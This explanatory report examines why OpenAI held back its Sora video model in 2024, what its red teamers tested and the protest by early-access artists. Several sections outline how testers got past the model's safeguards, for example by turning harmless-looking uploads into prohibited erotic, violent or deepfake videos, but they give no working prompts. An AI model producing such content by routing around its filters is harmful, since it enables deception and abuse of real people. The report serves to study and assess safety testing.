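# OpenAI's restricted access to the Sora video model before its public release in 2024

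## What did OpenAI announce in February 2024, and why did it say the public had to wait?

Sora is an AI model that generates video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, unveiled it on 15 February 2024. At first, only red teamers and some visual artists, designers and filmmakers could use it. OpenAI asked the red teamers to probe the model for harmful outputs and ways to misuse it. On 9 December 2024, 298 days after the announcement, OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers in a new version, Sora Turbo, which it described in its launch post, *Sora is here*, as much faster than the February model.

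OpenAI explained the wait mainly as a safety measure. Its staff spoke that month of misinformation, hateful content, bias and dangers they did not yet understand, and the company published the steps it would take before release. On the same page, it argued that some dangers become clear only once people use a system. That argument was in tension with its decision to keep most people from using Sora.

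### What the February model could do

In the technical report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), Tim Brooks, Bill Peebles and their colleagues at OpenAI described Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. Its clips were much longer than those from the startups Runway and Pika, whose existing video generators produced four seconds at a time, VentureBeat reported, though their users could extend a clip. OpenAI's samples included woolly mammoths trotting through a snowy meadow and a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Besides generating video from text, Sora could animate a still image, extend an existing video forwards or backwards in time, or change a video's setting and style.

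Sora is a diffusion model, which means it gradually turns noise into video. The researchers trained a network to compress video into a smaller numerical form. They then cut the compressed video into blocks, each covering a small area of the frame for a short time, and trained Sora to predict the clean blocks from noisy ones and a caption. To make a clip, Sora starts with blocks of random noise and cleans them over many steps, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Because Sora works on many frames together, a character who passes behind something usually looks the same when they reappear.

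In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, Jeong Joon Park, who develops generative 3D models at the University of Michigan, said the algorithm was almost identical to existing methods and that OpenAI had "just scaled it up" with more data and larger models. Yet seven months earlier, Park had told the same magazine that photorealistic video from text alone was far off. If specialists misjudged the pace that badly, people working on defences against fake video probably had no better warning.

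The model also made obvious mistakes. OpenAI said that a person in a Sora video might bite into a cookie and leave no bite mark, that the model could confuse left and right, and that it did not accurately model shattering glass.

### Two groups with different jobs

OpenAI's announcement page, *Sora*, listed a separate purpose for each group of early users. Red teamers were given access "to assess critical areas for harms or risks". OpenAI described them as experts in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias who would test the model adversarially. In red teaming, the tester acts as someone with bad intentions would. They ask for something the system should refuse, reword the request if it is refused, and tell the developers what got through so that they can block it.

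OpenAI asked the artists, designers and filmmakers for feedback on making the model "most helpful for creative professionals", which is product development. They might also find safety problems, but OpenAI did not ask them to look for any. The restriction therefore served a commercial purpose as well as a protective one from the first day, and OpenAI said so openly.

The general public got a preview of Sora. OpenAI wrote that it was sharing its research early to hear from people outside the company and to give the public a sense of what was coming. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and members of the Sora team collected prompts from users of X, ran them through the model and posted the results. Anyone could suggest a prompt, but OpenAI's staff chose which ones to run and which clips to show.

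The announcement contained no release date, and OpenAI did not say how many people it had admitted, how it had chosen them or how long their access would last. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in TechTarget's *OpenAI intros text-to-video model Sora, challenges rivals* that how a vendor qualifies the people who get access matters, as do the guardrails it puts around the model. OpenAI said on its user forum, in *Introducing Sora, our text-to-video model*, that as of 16 February there was no waitlist and no API (a connection through which outside developers could build on the model), and that people who wanted access should "stay tuned".

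### The steps OpenAI promised

OpenAI wrote that it would take "several important safety steps ahead of making Sora available in OpenAI's products". The page went on to describe six:

1. Red teamers with expertise in areas like misinformation, hateful content and bias would test the model adversarially.
2. OpenAI was building tools to detect misleading content, among them a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) able to tell when Sora had generated a video.
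3. OpenAI planned to add C2PA metadata to Sora's videos at a later point, if it put the model into one of its products.
4. Once Sora was in a product, a text classifier would check prompts and reject those that broke OpenAI's usage policies, such as requests for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery, celebrity likeness or other people's intellectual property.
5. Image classifiers would review the frames of every generated video before the user saw it.
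6. OpenAI would engage policymakers, educators and artists around the world, to understand their concerns and to identify positive uses.

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body with a standard for embedding signed information in a file to record where the file came from. Software can read this information, but viewers can't see it in the picture. A watermark, by contrast, is a mark on the picture itself.

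Some of these promises are much firmer than others. OpenAI said it had already developed the image classifiers, and it was carrying over the filters in steps 4 and 5 from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. It was still building the detection classifier and did not say whether anyone outside the company would be able to use it. The promise to add metadata was conditional. The last step is worded so loosely that almost any meeting with a policymaker would satisfy it.

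OpenAI also set no measure of success for any of the six. It did not say how often the filters would have to work, what finding by a red teamer would delay a release, or whether it would publish the findings. Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had done each one, but they had no standard fixed beforehand for judging whether it had done it well enough.

The detection classifier was needed. Scientific American reported that when Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, and colleagues ran existing detection algorithms on Sora's sample videos, the algorithms did only slightly better than chance. Lyu and Hany Farid, who studies fabricated media at the University of California, Berkeley, said OpenAI's measures were important but not enough to prevent all potential harms, because every safety feature has a work-around.

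### The reasons given that month

OpenAI's announcement page listed safety steps but did not explicitly say that the public had to wait because Sora was dangerous. A spokesperson was more direct with Axios, stressing in *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024) that the company did not plan to make Sora broadly available any time soon. OpenAI was still working on safety issues, including efforts to reduce misinformation, hateful content and bias and to label the output clearly as AI-generated.

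Brooks and Peebles gave the New York Times a broader reason than the spokesperson's. The newspaper's article, syndicated in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *OpenAI unveils AI that instantly generates eye-popping videos*, reported them as saying that OpenAI was holding Sora back because it was still working to understand the system's dangers. Unlike building a label or a filter, that work had no obvious end point, and OpenAI alone would decide when it had done enough.

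Aditya Ramesh, another member of the Sora team, raised the issue of photorealistic fakes with MIT Technology Review. Deepfakes are realistic fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people. Before Sora, forgers generally had to alter real footage with AI to make a fake video. Farid worried that text-to-video models remove the need for source material, and so speed up both political propaganda and deepfake pornography.

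Sora could also animate still images, so a user who supplied a photograph of a real person could, in principle, make that person appear to move. The text classifier on OpenAI's list would be of little help, since a prompt like "she turns and waves" names nobody. The list contained no separate check on supplied images, so the classifiers that review finished frames would have to catch the misuse. By December, OpenAI had named misuse of likeness as a risk in its *Sora system card*, which described the model's risks and safeguards, and it restricted uploads of faces at launch.

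Elections dominated outside commentary on the February announcement, but the announcement itself did not mention them. OpenAI gave them as a reason a little later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was wary of the year's elections and that the model was not technically ready. By March, the high cost of running Sora was a further reason, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*.

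### The New York Times account

The Times compared Sora with the four-second videos Runway had shown in April 2023, which it called blurry, choppy, distorted and disturbing. Ten months later, OpenAI had clips that looked as if they came from a Hollywood film. The Times wrote that the technology could speed up the work of experienced moviemakers and replace less experienced digital artists entirely. It could also become a quick and cheap way to make disinformation.

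On the second danger, the newspaper quoted Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington professor and the founder of True Media, a nonprofit that works to identify online disinformation in political campaigns. Etzioni said he was "absolutely terrified that this kind of thing will sway a narrowly contested election". His fear was about the whole class of tools and did not rest on any test of Sora. It helps explain why a close election is the hard case for OpenAI's approach, since correcting a filter after it fails would not undo the effect on the vote.

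The New York Times article reported that OpenAI was sharing Sora with a small group of academics and other outside researchers who would red team it. It didn't mention that OpenAI had also announced access for artists, designers and filmmakers, so someone who read only the Times would have thought the restricted release was purely a safety exercise.

The Times also reported that OpenAI was already watermarking Sora's videos to identify them as AI-generated, a step that was not on the company's list. OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove the watermarks, and the Times noted that they can also be hard to spot. The newspaper put its own "Generated by AI" label on the clips it published. A removable watermark still does some good, because many people share videos without editing them, but it does very little against the person Etzioni had in mind, who sets out to deceive.

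OpenAI told the Times that Sora's training data included publicly available videos and videos licensed from copyright holders, but declined to say how many videos it had used or give more detail about where they came from. The newspaper suggested that OpenAI might be withholding this information to keep an advantage over competitors and because it already faced several lawsuits over copyrighted material. The Times disclosed that it had filed one of those lawsuits itself, having sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed copyright in its news content.

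That is a reason to treat the newspaper's guess about motives with some care. Still, OpenAI clearly said little about its training data, to others as well as to the newspaper. It left model and implementation details out of its technical report, and a spokeswoman gave the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson the same two categories, licensed and publicly available content, for a column that ran as Gulf News' *Sora*. Olson pointed out that Meta had disclosed more about a video model in 2022, which it said was trained on 10.7 million Shutterstock videos and 3.3 million YouTube videos. Such figures help outside researchers check for bias and creators find out whether a company has used their work. OpenAI's safety discussion did not cover what had gone into the model. Of its six steps, only the prompt filter concerns other people's intellectual property, and it governs what users may ask for.

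### How other outlets reported the restriction

Like the Times, CNBC and TechTarget simplified who could use Sora. In *OpenAI reveals new software that lets you create realistic video*, Field reported for CNBC that only a small group of safety testers had access. TechTarget described "red teamers such as visual artists, designers and filmmakers". This is the most misleading of these accounts, because it implies that people whom OpenAI had invited for creative feedback were checking the model for harm. Scientific American distinguished the two groups, with artists trying out beneficial uses and red teamers harmful ones.

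Press reports also differed on whether Sora had been released. In the Fortune article *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, Robison (2024) wrote that OpenAI had "released a new product", but the company had released only video clips. Robison did note that the clips were hand-picked to show the technology at its best. Axios correctly reported that Sora was still at the research stage and not yet in any OpenAI product.

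MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had no current plan to release Sora. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI’s Sora pushes us one mammoth step closer towards the AI abyss* (2024), which cited that article, OpenAI showed outlets sample clips in advance only after they agreed not to seek outside experts' opinions until the official announcement. Embargoes on publication are routine in technology journalism, but this one also restricted consultation, so reporters who accepted it had to prepare their first stories from OpenAI's own description of the model and its safeguards.

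Scientific American's writer did consult experts, and the article shows what outside scrutiny could add. It reported that in the Tokyo clip, a necklace was missing from some shots and a jacket grew longer partway through. It also described Lyu's failed detection trial. OpenAI published a technical report on the day of the announcement, though it left out most of what an engineer would want to know. Popular Science therefore went too far on one point when it complained that OpenAI had previewed Sora without a report.

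Some observers saw the early announcement as a competitive move. R. "Ray" Wang, the founder of Constellation Research, called it "a stake in the ground" against rivals, and Runway's chief executive replied to the news with "Game on." Irene Pasquetto, who studies misinformation at the University of Maryland, warned in Scientific American that overstating Sora's risks feeds the hype around AI, and that companies have a financial incentive to present their models as powerful. A company that withholds a model as too risky for the public also advertises how good the model is, so OpenAI had something to gain from giving safety reasons, though that doesn't make them false.

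### Learning from real-world use

At the end of its safety section, OpenAI wrote that despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. For that reason, it considered learning from real-world use "a critical component" of making AI systems safer over time. OpenAI had published the same two sentences word for word ten months earlier in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), so they were not written with Sora in mind.

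In its 2023 post, OpenAI argued that real users will find abuses that laboratory testers did not think of. If it offers a model through its own services, it can watch for misuse, act on it and build protections against what people do in practice, "not just theories about what misuse might look like". OpenAI added that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems, and that people need some experience of a technology to take part in decisions about it. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* states that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and contrasts this view with the company's earlier handling of GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use.

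OpenAI's handling of Sora in February 2024 looks more like its handling of GPT-2 than an application of the principle that ordinary use teaches a company what its testers cannot. If that principle is right, OpenAI missed those lessons for as long as it kept ordinary users out. Invited artists and red teamers were poor substitutes, because the artists had little reason to abuse the model and the red teamers were working through kinds of abuse that OpenAI had already named.

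OpenAI's 2023 post offers a way to reconcile the two. It said the company releases systems cautiously, to "a steadily broadening group of people", and that it had spent more than six months on GPT-4 before release and might sometimes need longer. On that reading, the red teamers and artists were the first of a growing group of users. The Decoder compared Sora with OpenAI's own rollout plan and placed it in an evaluation phase, with private betas and pilot projects to follow. Peebles still defended gradual release in a later interview about the successor model, Sora 2, for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, arguing that society and the technology should develop together. The preview served that aim to some extent, since people who had seen the Tokyo clip knew what a fake could now look like, but OpenAI could not learn from it how the public would misuse the tool. The February announcement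 also gave no schedule for expanding access, so whether the two could be reconciled this way depended on what the company did next.

Olson calculated that if Sora took as long to check as GPT-4 had, it could reach the public in August, about three months before the US presidential election. Olson wrote that OpenAI should seriously consider holding it until after the vote, but in the same column accepted OpenAI's premise that it is impossible to know how people will misuse such systems for propaganda "until they're out in the wild".

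## What did the red teamers test, and what changed as a result?

Outside red teamers tested Sora in two rounds before OpenAI began selling it. According to OpenAI's system card, the first round, in early 2024, used a model without the filters and blocks of a finished product. From September into December 2024, testers in nine countries tested the product on more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. In response to the testing, OpenAI tightened its filters and its handling of uploaded images of people. It also published figures on how well some of the filters worked, but not on how serious the remaining failures were.

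### A bare model, then a product

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it will produce and helps a developer decide which safeguards to build, but it can't show whether those safeguards will work. OpenAI made this point in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), published on 21 November, while the autumn testing was under way. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) added in a white paper with the same date, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, that only a system already in public use fully represents the safety of the product. The autumn testers had versions of Sora at various stages of completion, so their later results probably reflected the released version better than their early ones.

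The card doesn't give the number of testers or videos, or any findings, for the early-2024 round. It also doesn't describe any external red teaming between that round and September. External tests of the product therefore took up at most 100 of the 298 days that OpenAI kept Sora from the public. OpenAI also needed time to build safeguards before anyone could attack them. It made sense to start red teaming before the product was finished, too. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a research project by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance concluded that red teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development.

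### Who did the testing

OpenAI thanked 20 red teamers by name, along with the organisation Scale AI, which prepares data and runs tests for AI developers. It added that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. It did not give the red teamers' affiliations, although Ahmad and colleagues list testers' backgrounds and focus areas among the details a developer might disclose.

Some of the names match people with relevant expertise. Matt Groh is probably the Northwestern University researcher who, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Matthew Groh*, studies how people and AI work together to detect deepfakes. Herman Wasserman is probably the journalism professor at Stellenbosch University in South Africa who, according to Social Science Research Council's *Herman Wasserman*, directs its Centre for Information Integrity in Africa. If these matches are right, OpenAI kept its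 February promise to recruit specialists in misinformation. The testers have said little publicly, so nearly everything known about the campaign comes from OpenAI, which ran it.

The testers covered sexual and erotic content, violence and gore, self-harm, illegal content, and misinformation and disinformation. They used straightforward and adversarial prompts. They also uploaded a wide range of images and videos, including some of public figures, and tried to misuse Sora's tools for editing and combining clips. OpenAI also collected their impressions of bias but published no findings on it. The card's list of what they tested does not include hateful content, which OpenAI had named as a concern in February, though the list ends in "etc".

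OpenAI chose the testers, and its internal teams set the first priorities for testing, according to OpenAI's description of its usual practice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) distinguishes this kind of invited testing, citing OpenAI as an example, from research that outsiders can do on released systems without an invitation. Such outsiders have found many weaknesses in released models from OpenAI and other companies. Nobody could do that kind of research on Sora until its release in December.

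WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, runs a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes. Its director wrote in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* (Gregory, 2024) that WITNESS had warned OpenAI about fakes that borrow the visual style people associate with authentic footage, but that the company had not asked it to red team Sora.

### What OpenAI changed

The testers got past some of Sora's safeguards, and OpenAI said it used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, its blocklists (words and phrases that Sora screens for) and its classifier thresholds. A classifier typically scores each item, and the system blocks items whose score reaches the threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful material but also more innocent material.

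The largest change was to the handling of uploads, which had no separate check on OpenAI's February list. The testers found gaps in the filtering of both uploads and finished videos, and showed that harmless-looking uploads could be turned into prohibited erotic, violent or deepfake content. By launch, OpenAI was screening uploaded images and videos. It applied stricter thresholds to uploaded images than to text, and moderated uploads that included people more strictly still. It had also customised a GPT model to consider the prompt, upload and output together, which helps when neither the prompt nor the upload looks suspicious alone.

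OpenAI also built its evaluations from the red teamers' adversarial prompts, along with prompts written by early-access artists and synthetic prompts generated with GPT-4. Ahmad and colleagues explain how this worked for the image generator DALL·E 3. When testers found gaps, OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as seeds for many more, and a classifier then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. The company can reuse the attacks that testers find to test every later version.

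All this is good evidence that the testing affected the product. It is harder to say how much safer it made Sora, because OpenAI published no earlier figures to compare with the final ones.

### The under-18 classifier

The card's fullest results are for a classifier that predicts whether an image shows a real person under 18. Its **recall** is the share of images of real people under 18 that it flags, and its **precision** is the share of its flags that are correct. A classifier that flagged every image would have perfect recall but poor precision.

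OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. It wanted the classifier to flag realistic children and let everything else through, including cartoons and sketches of children, which its policy allows if they are not sexual.

| Type of image | Number tested | Flagged as a real child | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% |
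| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% |

The percentages for adults follow from the counts; OpenAI appears to have swapped the two in its own table. The headline figures work out as follows:

- Recall = 1,555 ÷ 1,589 = 97.86%
- Precision = 1,555 ÷ 1,921 = 80.95%, where 1,921 is the total number of flags

The classifier missed 34 realistic children. In Sora, such a miss could let a user animate a photograph of a real child. Other checks would still apply, including a search for known child abuse images and filters for sexual content involving minors, but any harm from a failure would fall on the child.

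A wrong flag instead limits what the user can make. Sora refuses to animate a flagged image, and it applies stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content when the flag comes from a text prompt. Of the 366 wrong flags, 323 fell on fictitious children. An illustrator trying to animate a picture-book character could expect a refusal about three times in ten, for something OpenAI's policy permits. That is a nuisance, and a serious one for some people's work, but it is a defensible tradeoff for missing fewer real children.

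Precision also depends on the share of uploads that show children. Nearly a third of OpenAI's test images showed realistic children. If 10,000 users each uploaded a photograph of a person and only 100 of the photographs showed children, a classifier with the same error rates would catch about 98 of the children and wrongly flag about 260 adults. Only 27% of its flags would be correct, though recall would not change. The 80.95% figure therefore applies to OpenAI's test set and can't be used to predict how often real users would be wrongly refused.

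OpenAI acknowledged research showing that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups, so adults in those groups would be wrongly refused more often. It published no results by race.

### The election and nudity tests

OpenAI reported that its filter against deceptive election content had 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision on about 500 synthetic prompts. It did not publish the underlying counts, but these percentages would result if, for example, the filter caught 222 of 226 deceptive prompts and wrongly blocked 28 acceptable ones.

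A synthetic test like this can check that a filter recognises the requests its makers expect and that an update hasn't broken it, but it is much weaker evidence of how the filter handles real users' requests. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate synthetic data, and the filter is also a language model, so one OpenAI model was probably classifying prompts that another had written. Someone trying to deceive voters may hide the purpose of a request in ways that GPT-4 wouldn't produce and the filter wouldn't catch.

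A request may not reveal the user's purpose. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which can be legitimate fiction but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. Sora's filters cannot detect a caption that a user later adds on another site. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor advisable to prevent every misuse of this kind, and relied partly on labelling the videos' origin. Gregory welcomed the labelling but said the red teaming had focused on prohibited content, which matters less when the context is what makes a video deceptive. Gregory also said elections are only one setting for political deception.

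Results for the successor model, Sora 2, varied widely with the test. OpenAI reported in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) that its safeguards stopped 95.52% of political persuasion that broke its rules. For NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora*, published that October, analysts gave the model 20 false claims and obtained videos for 16 of them. Twenty prompts make a very small test, but chance is unlikely to explain such a high failure rate. Both results can be right, since a false news claim need not count as political persuasion under OpenAI's rules. We can't infer from either how the 2024 version would have performed, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the election filter's 98.23% as evidence of protection against misinformation in general.

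The nudity test was smaller, with about 200 violating samples. OpenAI reported that its safeguards blocked 97.59% of them end to end, so roughly five got through. Even if the samples had been drawn at random from everything users might try, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. They were not random, and users can retry blocked requests. The test does show that the filters stopped most of the material OpenAI chose to try.

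In the same test, checks on prompts and uploads alone blocked 97.25%. Adding checks on the finished videos raised that by 0.34 percentage points, or about one sample. The video checks may help more against attacks that the test set did not include, but this test offers almost no evidence that they do.

### Severity and the decision to release

OpenAI said it had also developed evaluations for violence and self-harm, but the card contains no results for either. A year later, the company published Sora 2's results for both categories in that model's card, based on thousands of adversarial prompts. For violence and gore, OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards blocked 95.10% of violating content and allowed 97.00% of harmless content. For self-harm, the figures were 99.70% and 94.60%.

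None of the 2024 figures separates minor failures from serious ones. The nudity score counts a mildly suggestive clip the same as a sexual deepfake of a real person. Readers also can't calculate a failure rate from the 15,000 generations, because OpenAI did not say how many broke its rules. OpenAI may well have the information, since Ahmad and colleagues write that testers' reports commonly include a risk level, such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose it. If the Sora testers followed that practice, OpenAI could have published a simple count by risk level.

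As in February, OpenAI published no threshold for release, although Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". Readers therefore can't tell whether a recall of 97.86% for real children was well above the company's minimum or just short of what it had hoped for.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". It would be unfair to call the Sora testing theatre, because it exposed weaknesses that OpenAI then worked on. But the testing continued into December and Sora went on sale on the 9th, so OpenAI had at most nine days to deal with whatever the testers found that month. OpenAI has not said what they found, or whether it fixed all of it before the launch.

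## What did the artists do with their access, and why did some of them protest?

More than 300 people used Sora through OpenAI's early-access programme for artists. Over about nine months they made short films, a music video and a marble sculpture. Their feedback helped persuade OpenAI to let paying users download clips without a visible watermark. On 26 November 2024, a small group opened Sora to the public for about three hours to protest against what they saw as unpaid work and publicity for the company. Other participants defended the programme, and one called its terms "more than fair".

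### The programme and its terms

OpenAI's system card reported that the artists came from more than 60 countries and made over 500,000 requests to the model. That is roughly 1,700 requests per artist, or about six a day. Requests may not be directly comparable to the red teamers' 15,000 generations, but OpenAI clearly saw far more use of Sora by artists than by testers.

Access was free, and OpenAI did not generally pay for the testing. OpenAI told The Decoder that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details during development (*Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024). They did not have to give feedback or use Sora at all. André Allen Anjos, a musician who performs as RAC, said a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say about the programme (Tech.co, *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”*, 2024).

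Some participants did get money or other support. The Tribeca film festival and OpenAI commissioned five filmmakers to make shorts with Sora (Tribeca, *SORA Shorts*). OpenAI also helped with gallery exhibits, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'*. An artist from the programme, writing in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), mentioned travel at OpenAI's expense and an internal contest with prizes of around $1,500.

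The protesters also said that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it, but the Domus writer remembered the terms differently.

### The films and the work behind them

On 25 March 2024, OpenAI published work by seven artists and studios, along with praise for Sora from each of them. The director Paul Trillo said it was the first time "I've felt unchained as a filmmaker." OpenAI noted that the artists had edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated, but did not say how much editing they had done.

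The Toronto company shy kids used Sora to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, but the clips needed a great deal of work. Patrick Cederberg of shy kids described the process in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). Sora could not keep the character the same from one clip to the next. The balloon sometimes came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it, so the team recoloured it and removed the face by hand. They also could not get Sora to move the view up from the man's jeans to his head, because it kept the balloon in frame throughout, so they generated a tall picture and moved the crop up it. Many clips came out in slow motion, which no one could explain, and the team had to speed them up.

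Cederberg guessed that shy kids generated 300 times as much footage as they used, but warned, "My math is bad." The film contains about a minute and a half of footage, so that ratio would mean at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds each. Cederberg also spoke of "hundreds" of clips, which would make the ratio lower. By either estimate, the team discarded nearly all the footage it generated. Three people finished the film in one and a half to two weeks.

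Futurism complained that *Air Head* had needed more human work than OpenAI initially suggested. The criticism is fair in that OpenAI put too little emphasis on this work, though it had said that the artists edited their videos.

Trillo's next project took longer. He spent about six weeks using Sora to make a roughly four-minute video for "The Hardest Part", a song by the musician Ernest Greene, who records as Washed Out. The song and video were released on 2 May. Trillo used around 55 of some 700 clips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washed Out’s new music video was created with AI* (2024). The couple in the video look slightly different from clip to clip, and Trillo left some of these inconsistencies in. Greene and Trillo had considered hiring dancers and filming on location, but they lacked the time and money.

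Alexander Reben, OpenAI's first artist in residence, used Sora to make sculpture instead of film. Reben converted its imagery into 3D models, and a cutting machine carved one of them into a four-foot marble piece, according to an article carried by the MIT Media Lab.

Cederberg told No Film School, for *How Good is Sora Actually?*, that more people should be able to use Sora, because they would quickly realise "that you need people". The restriction made the need for people harder to see, because most of the public knew Sora only from finished work and clips that OpenAI had selected, while shy kids had a large collection of what Cederberg called "horrifying visuals".

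### What OpenAI learned

The filmmakers gave OpenAI feedback that its own researchers could not easily have produced. Cederberg told fxguide that the researchers had not been thinking like filmmakers before they approached artists, and that Sora's early response to camera directions was "kind of random". By mid-April, Cederberg estimated that a request for a camera pan worked about six times out of ten.

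According to OpenAI's system card for Sora, artists said a visible watermark limited what they could do with their clips, and this feedback informed the company's decision to let paying users download videos without one. Those files would still carry invisible C2PA metadata.

An artist would understandably not want a watermark on a finished film, but someone trying to pass off a fake as real footage would also prefer a clean copy and could pay for one. A screen recording of the video would not contain the metadata either. OpenAI had recruited the artists to make Sora more useful, and their advice led it to weaken a safeguard for all paying users.

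OpenAI also concluded that, on sensitive subjects, a storytelling tool would have to give artists more flexibility in some areas than a general-purpose tool like ChatGPT. It did not name the areas. It also learned from the same nine months of use where Sora needed tighter restrictions.

Sora's filters blocked some of the artists' prompts. It rejected Cederberg's request for an "Aronofsky type shot", after the director Darren Aronofsky, and also refused "Hitchcock zoom", a standard name for a camera technique. In December, the Domus writer, an artist, still found that some filters blocked harmless images and prompts. The writer thought these limits protected companies from lawsuits and bad press more than they protected the public, and wanted OpenAI to "teach rather than forbid". Teaching might work for careless users, but it would do little to stop someone who already knows that a deepfake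 is harmful and wants to make one.

### The protest of 26 November

On 26 November, a group calling itself PR Puppets put up a public page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Any visitor could type a description and receive a video of up to ten seconds. The group published an open letter with the page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, by Elwes, Akten and colleagues.

Word spread on X, and long queues formed. The artist Jake Elwes, who helped organise the letter, wrote in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) that users generated 217 videos before OpenAI cut off the page's access after three hours. OpenAI shut out every artist in the programme, including those not involved in the protest. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of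 artists*).

The public could generate videos with Sora but could not copy the technology, as Griffin (2024) explained in *OpenAI’s powerful video tool leaked by frustrated artists*. Many headlines called this a leak of Sora, and Artnet wrongly reported that the artists had released its code. Sora kept running on OpenAI's systems, so the company could cut off access. If the artists had released the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces, other people could have kept copies and run them without OpenAI's filters.

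The letter lists 17 artists and collectives as signatories, including Elwes, Memo Akten and CROSSLUCID, and also mentions anonymous testers. Press counts ranged from 16 to about 20, partly because some entries cover more than one person. The signature line describes them all as Sora testers, but Data Phoenix reported only that the group included at least two members of the programme. Even if all 17 had access, they made up about 6% of the 300 users. The group also invited the public to sign, and more than 630 people had done so by the next morning, according to Quartz. Those signatures are evidence of sympathy for the protest, but not of what other participants thought of the programme.

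### The letter's charges and OpenAI's reply

Elwes and colleagues wrote that hundreds of artists were testing Sora, finding bugs and giving feedback without pay, for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films, a reward the letter called minimal compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. The signatories felt they were "being lured into 'art washing'", by which they meant lending their reputations to the claim that Sora was a useful tool for artists. They also objected to the approval rule, which they thought made the programme look more like advertising than creative expression or critique.

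The protesting artists did not oppose AI in art, and pointed out that OpenAI would probably not have invited them if they had. They wanted OpenAI to become more open, and urged artists to use open-source video generators or train models on their own data. They acknowledged that many artists lack the hardware or skills for this.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation eight months earlier. When it published the seven works in March, Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies AI models trained on licensed or public-domain data, accused it of "artistwashing", VentureBeat reported. He was mainly defending artists outside the programme, whose work AI companies use for training without permission or payment, while the letter was mostly about how OpenAI treated the artists it had invited.

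OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". Spokesperson Taya Christianson told Gizmodo (*Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator*) that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped the company prioritise new features and safeguards. OpenAI also promised to keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes.

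This is a good answer to any suggestion that OpenAI forced artists to work, but it does not answer the complaint about pay. People can volunteer for work that a company ought to pay for, and OpenAI credits the artists in its statement with real contributions to the product. A later programme with Tribeca promised selected filmmakers production funding, but not payment for testing.

Anjos said most artists in the programme were "excited about being involved", Tech.co reported. Anjos added that the protesters' stance did not reflect the views of most participants, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. The Domus writer, an artist, agreed with many points in the letter but rejected its picture of participants as naive pawns. In the writer's view, they had gained months of free access to a remarkable tool, an advantage over other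 professionals and the chance to show their work. The writer also noted that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits and pulled out only weeks before release. Following their advice to use open-source tools, the writer argued, would have meant giving up on AI for lack of hardware and technical skill.

We can't tell from this what the typical participant thought. The silence of most of the 300 is weak evidence that they were content. Anyone who hoped for more exhibitions and paid travel had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and a confidentiality agreement can keep a critic quiet.

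The approval rule may well have applied to some artists, but it is doubtful that it applied to all. The Domus writer recalled being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights. In April, fxguide published a raw Sora image of the balloon with its unwanted face, so either OpenAI had approved a picture of its model's mistake or shy kids did not need approval. OpenAI may have given different people different terms, or changed the terms during the nine months. It neither confirmed nor denied the rule in its statement. When Artnet asked the protesters whether OpenAI had the legal standing to stop them sharing their outputs, they declined to answer and referred back to the letter.

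### Feedback, promotion and red teaming

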